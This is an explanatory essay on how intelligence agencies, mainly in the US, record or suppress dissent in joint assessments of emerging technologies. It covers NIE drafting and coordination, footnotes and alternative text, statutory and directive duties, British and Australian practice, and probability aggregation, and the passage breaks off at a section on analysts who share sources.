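# Recording Dissent in Intelligence Assessments of Emerging Technologies

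## How intelligence agencies write a joint assessment

In a joint intelligence assessment, several government agencies state their shared view of a foreign development, such as whether a country has a certain weapon or when it could build one. The agencies often disagree, particularly about new technologies, and the authors can either record the disagreement or choose wording that avoids it. A recorded dissent is a statement that a named agency or analyst rejects a judgement in the assessment, or holds it with more or less confidence.

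The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations. Nine belong to the Defense Department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is not part of any department. Others belong to departments that mainly do other work, such as the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research and the intelligence office of the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Director of National Intelligence leads the community through an office known as ODNI.

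Within that office, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) manages the drafting of joint assessments. Its core is a group of National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or a subject. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011), a report by Congress's own research arm, counted about 14 of them, including officers for cyber issues, for weapons of mass destruction and for science and technology. (Departures in 2026, which Griffin describes in *Estimating the estimators*, have since cost the council a number of its senior staff.)

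The council's most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the agencies' coordinated judgement on a major question. The series began in 1950, after American intelligence failed to warn clearly of the North Korean invasion of the South. Most joint products are now shorter, and the shortest are two-page memoranda. ODNI also publishes a yearly survey, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), whose chapter on technological challenges covers AI and quantum computing. The NIE has the most elaborate procedure, and the shorter products use parts of it.

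### From request to delivery

Senior civilian or military policymakers and Congress can request an NIE, and the NIC can begin one itself. In the 119th U.S. Congress, for instance, a House bill includes a section calling for an NIE on China's advances in biotechnology. The wording of the request limits what the agencies can later disagree about in print. In an NIE on whether a country is pursuing a technology, an analyst has no place to record a disagreement about when the technology will work.

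The deadline matters too. In the 1950s and 1960s an average NIE took six to eight weeks, and a big paper on Soviet forces took six to eight months. The 2002 NIE on Iraqi weapons, which Senate leaders wanted immediately, reached Congress in four weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. A short deadline mostly reduces the time for meetings, where an agency's vague unease either becomes a clear dissent or goes away.

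The next step is to write the terms of reference, an outline that sets the subject, the time frame, the main questions and who will draft what. In *Change and Continuity*, Kojm (2015), who chaired the NIC from 2009 to 2014, describes a compulsory peer review in which the other National Intelligence Officers read and discuss this outline, and later the draft. An earlier chairman had introduced the rule after the Iraq failure. The review lets officers from outside the subject ask why a question is missing. If nobody asks, the finished paper will have no paragraph on that question to which an agency could attach a dissent.

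The National Intelligence Officer in charge then picks one or more drafters, from ODNI or from one of the agencies. The choice matters because the draft dominates the discussion, and everyone else has to argue against its wording. Ford (1993), a former acting chairman of the NIC, calls this "the tyranny of an estimate's draft text" in *Estimative Intelligence*. Historically, most drafters came from the CIA. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that drafters were usually the analysts whose earlier papers the NIE drew on. So the first draft probably leans towards whichever agency had already written most on the subject.

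A disagreement can also disappear within the drafting agency before anyone outside sees it. On 19 June 1950 the CIA issued a memorandum on North Korea's military capabilities. A handful of junior analysts had wanted it to include a serious warning of invasion, but Ford recounts that the memorandum left out intentions over their objections. North Korea invaded six days later. The memorandum predates the NIE system, but the later procedure would not necessarily have revealed those analysts' view, because each agency presents a single position.

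Insiders call the next stage coordination. Agency representatives go through the text line by line and agree to the wording, change it or dissent from it. In a hypothetical case, a country has published a laboratory demonstration of a quantum sensor that can detect submarines, and the draft NIE says the country will probably field a working version within five years. Navy intelligence agrees, but the Energy Department's analysts, who know the physics better, think at least ten years is more likely.

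The meeting can go several ways from here:

- Energy's analysts show that the sensor worked only under conditions that no ship could maintain, and the Navy comes round. The disagreement has gone, and for a good reason.
- The chair offers a sentence that both can sign: the country "could field a working sensor in the coming years". Nobody dissents from that, because it fits both views. Someone planning a submarine fleet learns nothing from it.
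- Energy holds out and puts on record that it considers fielding within five years unlikely.
- Energy's representative is junior, or tired, or has bigger fights to pick elsewhere in the paper, and lets the sentence stand.

It is hard to say how often negotiation softens judgements. Ford reports that readers of the older NIEs often complained of getting "porridge". According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, who had run the estimates process as deputy head of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation watered judgements down. Kojm insists that settling differences in advance did not have this effect from 2009 to 2014. Kojm is describing Kojm's own record, but by then the law also required the Director to bring differences to policymakers' attention, so practice may have changed. None of the three gives a count of softened judgements.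 The meetings were also useful, because representatives sometimes dropped a far-fetched argument after colleagues from other agencies had gone through the evidence with them.

Agencies do not settle these disputes by voting. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection of essays by the historian who ran the board from 1952 to 1967, sets out the founding rule. The estimate belonged to the Director (then the Director of Central Intelligence). The agency heads could try to persuade him but could not outvote him, even with a clear majority, and he could not force them to agree. Those who still disagreed could dissent in a footnote. The conclusions of an NIE still count as the Director's official position, so the main text may differ from what most agencies think, and a dissent may express the majority view.

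After the working-level meetings, the agency heads discuss the text at the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. In Ford's description of the board's predecessor, the heads can approve the estimate, revise it or send it back, and a head who still disagrees can have a dissent, called alternative text, placed beside the main judgement in the body of the paper. Kojm tried to leave only one or two contested points for the heads to resolve at this meeting, and twice cancelled a meeting because the gaps were too wide to close. This is a sensible use of the heads' time, but it also means that the sharpest disagreements can delay an estimate when the policymaker might have been better off with a divided paper on time.

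The approved NIE goes to the President, senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress, but a dissent printed in it may still go unread. The average NIE grew from 36 pages in 2006 to 68 in 2009. Kojm cut it to about three pages of key judgements and at most 20 pages of analysis, and showed important differences in the key judgements because he thought they were the only part all senior readers were likely to see. Far fewer people read a dissent on page 15. If officials later release an unclassified summary, it will leave out more of the nuance.

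### Dissent, alternatives and objections to policy

People use the word "dissent" for at least three activities, and an assessment can contain plenty of one while lacking another.

Dissent here means a disagreement between agencies or analysts about what is true or likely. In the invented case, Energy believes the sensor will take longer, and the assessment attributes that view to it by name.

The analysts who write an assessment do the analysis of alternatives themselves, and they may do it even when nobody disagrees. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, governs this work and defines it as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain events, explore near-term outcomes or imagine possible futures. The directive calls it particularly important where uncertainty is large or where an improbable event would have a large effect.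 The analysts writing the sensor estimate might all expect fielding in ten years and still devote a paragraph to the possibility that the published demonstration is a deception. That paragraph tells the reader what else could be true, but not whether any agency believes it, so a section on alternative scenarios is a poor substitute for a dissent. If an agency accepts such a section as a compromise, its hypothesis appears in print without any record that the agency holds it. The directive covers disagreement between agencies under a separate standard, which says that significant differences should be fully considered and brought to the customer's attention.

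Objection to policy is disagreement about what the government ought to do. Since 1971, State Department employees have been able to send such objections to the department's leadership through its Dissent Channel. An employee could use it to argue against sanctions on the country with the sensor while accepting everything in the NIE. Intelligence analysts are supposed to keep policy preferences out of their judgements, but the separation has never been perfect. In the early decades of the NIE, the State Department told its intelligence bureau to take the views of the policy desks into account. The bureau's representatives sometimes came to coordination meetings to defend a departmental policy, and the objections they recorded looked like analytic dissents.

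### Likelihood and confidence

Two agencies can also disagree about a judgement without either calling it wrong, because a judgement has both a likelihood and a confidence level, which readers tend to confuse. Likelihood is how probable an event or fact is. The confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, rates the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement.

For likelihood, ODNI prescribes seven bands, with two sets of words to choose from:

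| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages authors from mixing the two sets of terms, and those who do must add a note that the terms mean the same. The probability ranges vary in width and exclude 0 and 100 per cent. "Likely" covers everything from slightly above 50 to 80 per cent, so two agencies may agree on the word while estimating quite different probabilities.

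Still, giving probability terms fixed meanings solves an old problem, which is that analysts can agree on a phrase without agreeing on the odds. In 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When somebody later polled the board that had issued it, one member had meant odds of about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another had meant 20 to 80, and the others were scattered in between. The present directive dates from after the Iraq failure, but Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* argues that many of the reforms of that period revived experiments of the 1970s.

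There is no comparable numerical scale for confidence. The directive says that confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. It forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that fielding is unlikely" may notice only "high" or only "unlikely". In the sensor case, the Navy and Energy might agree that fielding within five years is unlikely, say one chance in three. Energy could hold this view with moderate confidence based on the physics, and the Navy with low confidence because all the evidence is two published papers and one informant. A policymaker would want to know about this difference in confidence, since an estimate held with low confidence could change a lot with the next report.

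### Why emerging technologies divide the agencies

Intelligence on any subject is, in Ford's words, almost always "scarce, ambiguous, full of gaps". The problem is worse for new technologies, because a secret programme at an early stage has no parades or test ranges to photograph. Analysts may have only evidence of some purchases and a few scientific papers, and the same object can fit two explanations. The 2002 judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme depended largely on aluminium tubes, which most agencies, but not all, believed were meant for enriching uranium.

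Emerging technologies have few precedents. An analyst looking at a country's new ballistic missile can compare it with dozens of earlier programmes. When nobody has built the technology yet, analysts often rely on their own side's experience, which differs between agencies. For a time the US Air Force would have dissented from any estimate that the Soviet Union might be considering mobile intercontinental missiles, because its own leadership had decided that moving such missiles by rail was impractical. Budgets can also influence dissent. When the Air Force hoped for money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it would dissent from statements that Moscow had little interest in the idea. Estimators at the time inferred that it was dissenting to help its case for funding, but admitted that this might be unfair.

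The next difficulty is that expertise is often concentrated in one or two groups. In the early 1950s, a specialist committee itself wrote the yearly estimate of the Soviet atomic programme, in prose that mainly scientists could follow. When only one agency understands a subject, the others can hardly catch its mistakes, so readers can learn little from the absence of dissent. If two agencies understand it and disagree, the rest have to choose which to trust.

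Agencies can also disagree about whether a laboratory result will lead to a usable weapon. Even if they all accept that the quantum sensor worked on a bench, it must also work at sea, survive rough handling, go into production and fit into the way a navy hunts submarines before it matters in a war. Suppose one agency gives each of these four steps an 80 per cent chance within five years, provided the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of all four is then about 41 per cent, which is "unlikely" in the directive's vocabulary. Another agency that gives each step a 90 per cent chance gets about 66 per cent, or "likely". The two agencies differ by only ten percentage points on each step, and with so little evidence neither can easily show that the other is wrong.

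## Footnotes, alternative text and legal duties to report disagreement

On 20 October 1950 General Walter Bedell Smith, thirteen days after becoming Director of Central Intelligence, met the heads of the other intelligence organisations and read them a memorandum on how national estimates would work. The CIA would assemble each estimate from the best opinion in all the agencies, and the agency heads would collectively judge the final text. An agency head who could not accept the Director's findings could say so in a footnote.

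According to Kent's *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976), the first draft of the memorandum gave the agencies a collective "responsibility" for approving estimates. The CIA's general counsel pointed out that this responsibility belonged to the Director alone, and the version Smith read out used "judgment" instead. The change suits a system with dissents, because officials who share responsibility for a text more or less have to agree on it. If they only give their judgment, they can disagree in print and leave the Director to stand by the rest.

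US intelligence agencies gained a right to dissent in February 1946, when the committee of cabinet secretaries that supervised intelligence ordered that joint reports note any substantial dissent by a participating agency. In December 1947 the National Security Council asked for an "agreed statement" of the dissent, which gave the majority some say over the minority's wording, but later versions of the rule dropped "agreed". From September 1948 an agency could concur, concur with a comment, or dissent. It had to consider factual errors, the validity of the conclusions, missing considerations and misleading emphasis. A 1953 rule let any agency dissent from any feature of an estimate. The dissent had to identify the dissenter and state the dissenter's position, but it did not have to give reasons.

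### The customs of the footnote

A dissent usually began at the working-level meetings, when an agency's representative reserved the right to disagree. Kent never attended the internal discussions that followed, but he guesses that the agency's head had to decide before the board met whether to dissent outright, join a colleague with a similar view, or try once more to get the Director to soften the text. On the day of the board meeting, staff put copies of the dissents at each member's place, so anyone entering the room could see from the pile how divided the meeting would be.

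Sometimes a dissent came without warning. In April 1962 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked the board to withdraw an estimate on Laos because he had heard President Kennedy make a remark about policy there that seemed to make the estimate irrelevant and perhaps offensive. The chairman refused but told Hilsman he could dissent from the whole estimate. His dissent, almost a thousand words long, was printed at the end, and the cover noted the exception. If he had not had that option, the dispute would have been over whether the President saw the estimate at all.

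Custom left the wording of a footnote almost entirely to the dissenter, who could, as one director put it, print the Lord's Prayer. There were a few limits:

- One dissenter wrote several hundred words against a passage in an estimate on Soviet forces, and wanted all of them repeated under the matching conclusion at the front, where busy readers would see them. The chairman made him shorten the front version and refer readers to the full one.
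- Dissenters could not insult the majority. Allen Dulles, Smith's successor, warned one of them that he would answer an abusive footnote with a footnote of his own, and that this could go on for some time. Dissenters learned to start their harsher sentences with "It is the opinion of".
- An agency could not point out that it had once dissented alone in favour of a view that the others had since adopted.

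The ban on "I told you so" kept the tone civil, but it also kept useful information from the reader. In the sensor case from the previous section, a policymaker would want to know if the Energy Department had been right, against the other agencies, about the last three sensors. Keeping such a record is hard. For almost three years in the 1950s, the estimates office checked more than a hundred NIEs against later events, and Kent was relieved when the exercise lapsed. The checks worked best for things one can count or date, such as economic growth or the year a weapon entered service. This is mildly encouraging for technology, where the agencies often disagree about a date. For much else, the office could compare an old estimate only with a newer one.

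At first, footnotes gave a dissenter's title but not the name. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, noticed some dissents by the intelligence chiefs of the armed services and asked the Director, "Who is this nameless dissenter?" From that November, footnotes gave the name too. McNamara had reason to be annoyed, because he had created the Defense Intelligence Agency partly so that the Pentagon would take a single position. The service intelligence chiefs had lost their seats on the board in 1964 but kept the right to dissent. The estimates office was glad they had, because it had feared getting all its military analysis through a single channel.

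Kent also valued footnotes because an intelligence chief who had put an objection on record had less excuse for taking it privately to higher officials. During a briefing for President Eisenhower on Soviet forces, an Air Force general interrupted to say that he disagreed with a finding. Eisenhower asked whether the estimate had a footnote to that effect. It did not, and Dulles had never heard of the objection, so the President told him to withdraw the paper and take it through coordination again. The other agencies considered the general's argument, only the head of Air Force intelligence accepted it, and it went into a footnote. Eisenhower could then see that the objection had persuaded no other agency, which he could not have learned from the interruption.

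### From the foot of the page to the body of the text

An early example of what is now called alternative text came out of an awkward meeting. In February 1956 the agencies were estimating how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. All the other members of the board expected very strong and united opposition. Dulles thought there was an even chance of avoiding the worst consequences if the shipment was moderate and mostly defensive. The estimate was his by rule, so he could have put his own view in the text and left the others to dissent in a footnote. He invited them instead to write paragraph 5, beginning with the words "The majority of the members", and wrote paragraph 6 himself. (The United States sent no arms at that point, so nobody found out who was right.)

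Pulcini (2022), *Breaking the ONE*, a history of estimates from President Johnson to President Carter, describes an estimates office that usually pushed for consensus and put the disagreements it could not reconcile in footnotes. By the late 1960s Pentagon officials were asking whether to give alternative assessments more room, particularly after a dispute over the warheads of a new Soviet missile. McNamara's support helped to preserve the old process for a while. In 1973 the Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby, abolished the office and reorganised the way the agencies produced estimates.

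Footnotes remained in use after the office closed. The State Department's bureau used them to record its doubts about Iraqi weapons, and after the failure of the 2002 estimate a presidential commission recommended that agencies flag their disagreements clearly. In April 2006 senior officials told reporters that including dissents had become more routine. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Office Gives Dissenters Their Due*, critics had complained that agencies sometimes overlooked dissents, withheld them from policymakers or reduced them to footnotes. Thomas Fingar, who then chaired the NIC, counted the change among the achievements of the Director of National Intelligence's first year. He had run the State Department's bureau when it dissented on Iraq, so he also knew the problem from working at a dissenting agency. But these officials were describing their own reform,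 and they gave no count of dissents before and after it.

By 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, an NIE could carry alternative views either in its text or in footnotes. The NIC had also told Congress, according to another Congressional Research Service report, that it was trying to explain why agencies disagreed and to display their disagreements prominently in the Key Judgments, the summary at the front. The explanation is probably more useful, because a busy reader learns little from a prominent dissent without a reason except that agencies disagree.

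### What the law and the directive require

In a report of December 2011, the Congressional Research Service quoted wording from the National Security Act that is not in the current provision, which Congress added in 2004. The quoted wording requires NIEs to include alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", which would let the NIC leave out a dissent simply by considering it inappropriate. The phrase seems to come from the 1992 law that first gave the NIC a basis in statute, because the report cites an older section number. Eight days later, the Congressional Research Service published another report with the current wording.

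That wording, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, is that the NIC shall produce national intelligence estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". The Council no longer has an explicit right to decide whether a dissent is appropriate. It does keep a good deal of discretion:

- The views that count are those of "elements", which means agencies. An analyst whose own agency does not adopt the objection has no claim to space.
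- Congress set no threshold for an alternative view. The Council can treat a complaint as a matter of wording and settle it there.
- The provision has no rule on where the dissent goes, how long it may be or whether it needs reasons. One sentence on page 60 would do.
- The duty covers NIEs. The same section defines a wider category of Council products, which takes in any other assessment that gives the judgement of the community as a whole, but it does not extend the duty to them. As the Congressional Research Service noted, the Director could in theory use less formal papers to give analysis without the alternate views.

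The Council members who decide how much space to give a dissent are not independent of the Director, either. The Director can dismiss them at will, and a dissent disputes the main text of an NIE, which is the Director's official position.

ODNI's analytic standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, apply to many more papers because they cover the agencies' own products as well as joint ones. The relevant sentence is easy to miss because it comes at the end of the seventh of nine tradecraft standards, under a heading about explaining whether a judgement has changed since the last paper. Under this standard, when analysts differ significantly in their judgements, for instance across two agencies, they should weigh the difference properly and bring it "to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read the papers.

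Analysts and their managers have to interpret almost every part of this standard. ODNI does not define "significant" or specify who must tell customers about a difference, or whether the paper itself must mention it. A briefer who mentions at the end of a meeting that Energy disagrees has arguably complied. The directive says only that analysts *should* report significant differences, although it says they *must* use the prescribed probability terms. All the standards also apply "in a manner appropriate to" the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so an analyst can easily argue that a two-page memorandum due by the evening has no room for a disagreement.

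The directive has some force. Each agency must review its own papers against the standards and report on the reviews every year, and an analyst can complain to ODNI's analytic ombuds. Reviewers can spot a badly expressed probability by reading the finished paper, but they may miss a disagreement that the authors negotiated away unless they also see the drafts or talk to the people involved.

### What a useful dissent contains

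Carlin draws on long experience of writing dissents in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005). Carlin ran the Northeast Asia division of the State Department's intelligence bureau from 1989 to 2002, and thinks the bureau probably dissented in more footnotes for its size than any other intelligence organization in the world. According to Carlin, a footnote disputing X should take the form "No, Y because", followed by the reasons. Many footnotes are reduced to "No, not X" for lack of space, and others contain only the objection that there is too little evidence for X.

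In the sensor case, the draft NIE has the country probably fielding a submarine-detecting sensor within five years. A bare dissent would be:

> The intelligence office of the Energy Department does not agree that the country will probably field the sensor within five years.

With three more sentences it becomes much more useful:

> The Energy Department's intelligence office judges that the country is unlikely to field the sensor within five years and more likely to need at least ten. It accepts that the laboratory demonstration was genuine. But in both published papers, the sensor worked only when nothing near it vibrated, and the office knows of no way to achieve this on a ship. A successful trial on a moving vessel would change its judgement.

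A reader of the second version learns who disagrees, which judgement they reject, what they would put in its place, what they accept, and which evidence they weigh differently. An official planning a submarine fleet can ask the Navy's analysts whether they know something about vibration that Energy does not. Intelligence collectors know to look for sea trials. An official who reads the first version can only count the agencies on each side, and a lone dissent looks weak even when the dissenting agency has the physicists.

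The last sentence of the longer version is easy to leave out. In the directive, ODNI asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their judgements, and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. A dissent is part of the paper, so presumably it should meet the same standard. Naming an indicator also carries a risk that writing only "not X" avoids, because the others can check in two years whether the dissenter was right.

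Sometimes an agency can honestly say only that there is not enough evidence for a judgment, and it should not invent an alternative to look constructive. It can still name the evidence it doubts. If the Department of Energy thinks the only informant behind a five-year estimate is repeating a newspaper article, saying so is more useful to the reader than offering a different date.

A good dissent also depends on a clear main text. Kent and some colleagues thought the purpose of a dissent was to define the difference as precisely as possible, which gave both sides an interest in making both texts clear. They rather regretted the freedom that custom gave to dissenters. If the main text gives only "probably within five years" and doesn't explain why the Navy is unworried by vibration, the reader sees only Energy's reasoning, however careful its paragraph is.

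### Why agencies keep quiet

The scarcity of footnotes needs explaining, because the formal right to dissent has existed since 1946 and, according to Carlin, analysts rarely agree on anything.

Much of the explanation seems to lie with the analysts' superiors. Carlin describes analysts who were quite willing to take a footnote and managers who lost their nerve and wondered whether the point was worth the trouble of contradicting an official assessment. Colleagues treated a footnote as bad manners. One dissent could look dignified, but an agency that attached several to the same paper began to look like a complainer. This is an unfortunate incentive, because an agency that rejects a paper's basic assumption will disagree with it in several places.

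A doubtful agency could also stay silent and hope that the State Department's bureau would object. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that several agencies share a doubt, that each gains *b* if any of them puts it on record, and that an agency that does so loses *c* in time and goodwill, with *c* smaller than *b*. If *n* agencies decide independently and use the same strategy, then in equilibrium each stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that nobody dissents is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). When *c* is half of *b*, that chance is 25 per cent with two doubting agencies and about 42 per cent with five. So a doubt that more agencies share can be less likely to appear. Real agencies talk to each other beforehand and know which of them usually volunteers, so the numbers are only illustrative. But even when the usual volunteer dissents, the reader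 sees only one dissenter and doesn't learn that other agencies privately agreed.

The majority can also remove a dissent without answering it. Carlin strongly hints that drafters sometimes changed the main text late, so that a footnote looked pointless and had to come out at the final meeting, although the dispute remained. If the drafters changed "within five years" to "in the coming years", Energy's footnote about five years would no longer apply, and Energy would have to write a new dissent against a sentence too vague to reject.

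Analysts face the same pressure inside each agency. Grossman (2016), in *Giving Intelligence Analysts Their Voices Back*, describes a "corporate product" that presents the view of the whole organisation and masks disagreement to keep a single analytic line. Robert Gates promoted this approach in the 1980s, and as Director in 1992 he told a CIA audience to discard the academic idea that their work was their own. Grossman writes that analysts often have to fight their own management to get a dissent into the final text, that most give up, and that some adjust their views to protect their reputations. Grossman, a former daily intelligence briefer at the Defense Intelligence Agency, concedes that published papers had started to include somewhat more differing views. Neither Grossman nor Carlin counts abandoned dissents, and both were arguing a case in the press. But they come from different agencies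 and wrote eleven years apart, on either side of the reforms that officials had praised in 2006.

Grossman proposes letting one or more analysts send policymakers a signed, article-length "analyst perspective" without coordination or review by managers. They could do so only when they had no other recourse, perhaps a few times a year, and they could not recommend policy. Unlike the statutory duty, this would help analysts whose agency had suppressed their objection. But without coordination, nobody from another agency would have tested the argument. Eisenhower got more from his general's objection by sending it back through the process than he would have from reading it as a separate article. As a compromise, other agencies could be allowed to attach a short reply but not to change the text.

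### British consensus and an Australian duty

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which sits in the Cabinet Office, works by consensus. Its members are the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A central staff drafts an assessment, specialists from the departments review it, and the committee agrees on one text. Members can press for caveats, such as that the evidence is thin or fits two explanations. By custom, however, they do not use footnotes to reject a judgement that the others accept. An agreed British assessment therefore commits some of the departments that will act on it, as well as the agencies that supplied the intelligence, whereas American estimates come, at least formally, from intelligence organisations alone.

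Australian officials were also expected to seek agreement, but the law set out what had to happen if they failed. The *Office of National Assessments Act 1977* created an office to assess international developments, under a Director-General whom nobody could direct on the content or conclusions of an assessment. Section 8 required the Director-General to consult a board about every assessment, before sending it out if practicable. The main board included officials from Foreign Affairs and Defence, a member of the armed forces and an economist from elsewhere in the public service. A second board dealt with mainly economic subjects. If the Director-General and the board disagreed significantly, they had to try to reach agreement. If they could not, the Director-General had to send every recipient of the assessment a statement of the matters on which they differed.

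This is much firmer than the American rules in one respect, because everyone who received an assessment had to receive the statement of any unresolved difference in due course, and the Director-General had no discretion over this. But the duty had gaps. It applied to a difference between the Director-General and the board, so if only the Defence official objected and the rest of the board sided with the Director-General, it is doubtful that anyone had to send a statement. The statement had to set out the matters in dispute, but not the reasons, the evidence or the names, so "Quantum sensor, date of fielding" might have been enough. Section 8 also covered only "assessments" of matters of national importance. It excluded the office's "reports" on current matters, much as the American duty for NIEs excludes short papers.

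Section 8 is no longer current Australian law. In 2018 the government expanded the office into a new Office of National Intelligence, and the Australian Parliament's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2018–19* explains that a companion bill provided for the repeal of the 1977 Act. The Australian Parliament's *Office of National Intelligence Act 2018* (2018) keeps a National Assessments Board, in sections 47 to 51. The successor to section 8 is clause 23 of the Australian Parliament's *Office of National Intelligence Bill 2018* (2018), headed "Consultation with National Assessments Board". What Australian officials must now tell the readers of a disputed assessment depends on the wording of that provision, not on the statement that section 8 required.

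### Consensus or recorded dissent

There is a serious case for the British practice. Readers of an assessment often have to make a decision, and may have less time and knowledge than any of the people who disagree. A Sun Journal report on three American disputes raised the concern that officials could not get clear guidance from a divided intelligence community. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, replied that disputes were uncommon but absolutely necessary. Requiring consensus also makes people examine their disagreement more thoroughly. If Energy and the Navy both have to sign the same sentence, they must keep talking about vibration until one persuades the other or they find out exactly where they differ, whereas a footnote lets them stop before they have done either. Because everyone has signed, it is also true that nobody can disown the judgement if it turns out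 badly.

The Congressional Research Service warned that people debating a National Intelligence Estimate in public could misunderstand how its main and alternate views fit together and pick whichever one suited them. An agency can also dissent in its own interest, as the Air Force may have done over the nuclear-powered aircraft. A right to dissent lets such an agency argue its case in a paper that goes to the President.

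There is a fairly strong reply to the objection that recording dissent makes an estimate less clear. A reader of a divided American estimate who wants a single answer can use the main text, and the dissent adds only a paragraph. A consensus text is clear only if its authors agree. If they don't, it may fall back on a vague phrase such as "in the coming years", which is no easier to act on than two opposed judgements.

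The concern about shared responsibility is harder to dismiss, because a dissent can be a lazy way out of an argument. The Australian sequence seems the best answer. The parties must first try to agree, and the reader learns of their difference only if they fail. They still have most of the pressure to talk, but no longer have to pretend to agree. This would work less well under a tight deadline, when the parties might make only one phone call before reporting that they disagree.

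Grossman answers the concern about policymakers picking favourites by saying that they already do so regularly, and that many of them see much of the same raw reporting as the analysts. This only partly answers the concern, because an official who quotes a named agency can defend that choice more easily than one who quotes a stray report, so printed dissents could make the habit worse. But an opponent of that official can quote the majority's reasons from the same page. If the assessment contains only a vague consensus sentence, each side can claim that the whole intelligence community supports it, and nobody can use the text to show otherwise.

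A name and a reason at least let the reader discount a self-interested dissent. Attribution matters more for new technologies than for most subjects because so few people understand them. If a consensus text mentions only that some experts expect a sensor to take ten years or more, the reader cannot tell whether those experts are the Energy Department's physicists or two sceptics in an office that has never worked on sensors.

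## Stating disagreement in probabilities and confidence levels

Suppose five analysts each estimate the chance that a state will field a new weapon within two years. Four of them put it at 85, 80, 80 and 75 per cent, and the fifth puts it at 20. Their joint paper needs a single judgement, and the simplest way to get one is the plain average:

> p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (85 + 80 + 80 + 75 + 20) / 5 = 68 per cent

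An alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80 per cent means odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. One averages these and converts the result back into a probability:

> L = (1/n) × Σ ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]
>
> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The five log-odds are 1.73, 1.39, 1.39, 1.10 and −1.39. Their average is 0.84, which converts to about 70 per cent.

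On ODNI's seven-band scale, 68 and 70 per cent are both "likely". Five analysts who had all answered 68 would have produced the same word, but they would all be moderately unsure. In the divided group, nobody's estimate is very close to 68 per cent. Four analysts think the weapon is coming and one thinks it probably isn't, so the fifth has presumably either noticed or missed something. A policymaker would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the word "likely" that the analysts disagreed.

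The choice of formula matters more when somebody gives an extreme estimate. If the fifth analyst had answered 1 per cent, the plain average would drop only to 64, but the log-odds average would fall to 55, on the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely". An answer of zero would reduce the log-odds average to zero whatever the other four thought. The median would stay at 80 in both cases, which amounts to ignoring the dissenter. There are arguments for each method, but all of them reduce five estimates to a single number that does not show the disagreement.

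An assessment can keep a dissenting estimate by adding one sentence: "Four of the five analysts put the chance between 75 and 85 per cent, but the fifth puts it at 20 per cent because the state has not yet tested the engine." This works only if the analysts wrote down their own numbers before they started negotiating a shared estimate.

Asking what a word means may not help either. A few days after the 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he personally put the odds of an attack at about 65 to 35, but others on his board had meant very different odds.

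### When a dissent would change the decision

Now suppose a government can buy a defence against the weapon. It costs 30 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the state fields the weapon, but is worthless otherwise. The expected gain is 100*p* − 30, so the purchase pays only if *p* is above 30 per cent. At the average of 68 per cent, the gain is 38. The four analysts in the majority would each expect a gain of between 45 and 55. The dissenter would expect a loss of 10 and would be the only one to advise against buying.

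The government should probably still go ahead with the purchase if it has no special reason to trust one analyst over four. Let *q* be the chance that the dissenter's figure of 20 per cent is right, and assume that otherwise the majority's average of 80 per cent is right. The overall probability is then 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which falls below 30 per cent only when *q* is above five sixths. A policymaker would therefore have to be more than about 83 per cent sure that the dissenter was right to justify cancelling.

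If the defence costs 60 units, buying it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 60 per cent, and the average estimate still supports the purchase. But now a policymaker who gives the dissenter more than one chance in three of being right should not buy. Analysts often don't know what decisions their readers will use an assessment for or what those decisions will cost, so they are badly placed to judge that a dissent is too small to matter.

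A recorded dissent also shows where further investigation would be useful. Suppose the policymaker gives the dissenter a one in five chance of being right and could find out which side is right before buying. At a price of 60, buying immediately has an expected gain of 8. Finding out first raises the expected gain to 16, because the government then buys only if the majority is right. The answer is therefore worth up to 8 units, compared with only 2 at a price of 30. If all five analysts had said 68, there would be no dispute to investigate.

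### Counting agencies that share sources

The strength of a four-to-one majority depends on how the four reached their view. If they all relied on the same informant and the informant was lying, they are all wrong for the same reason.

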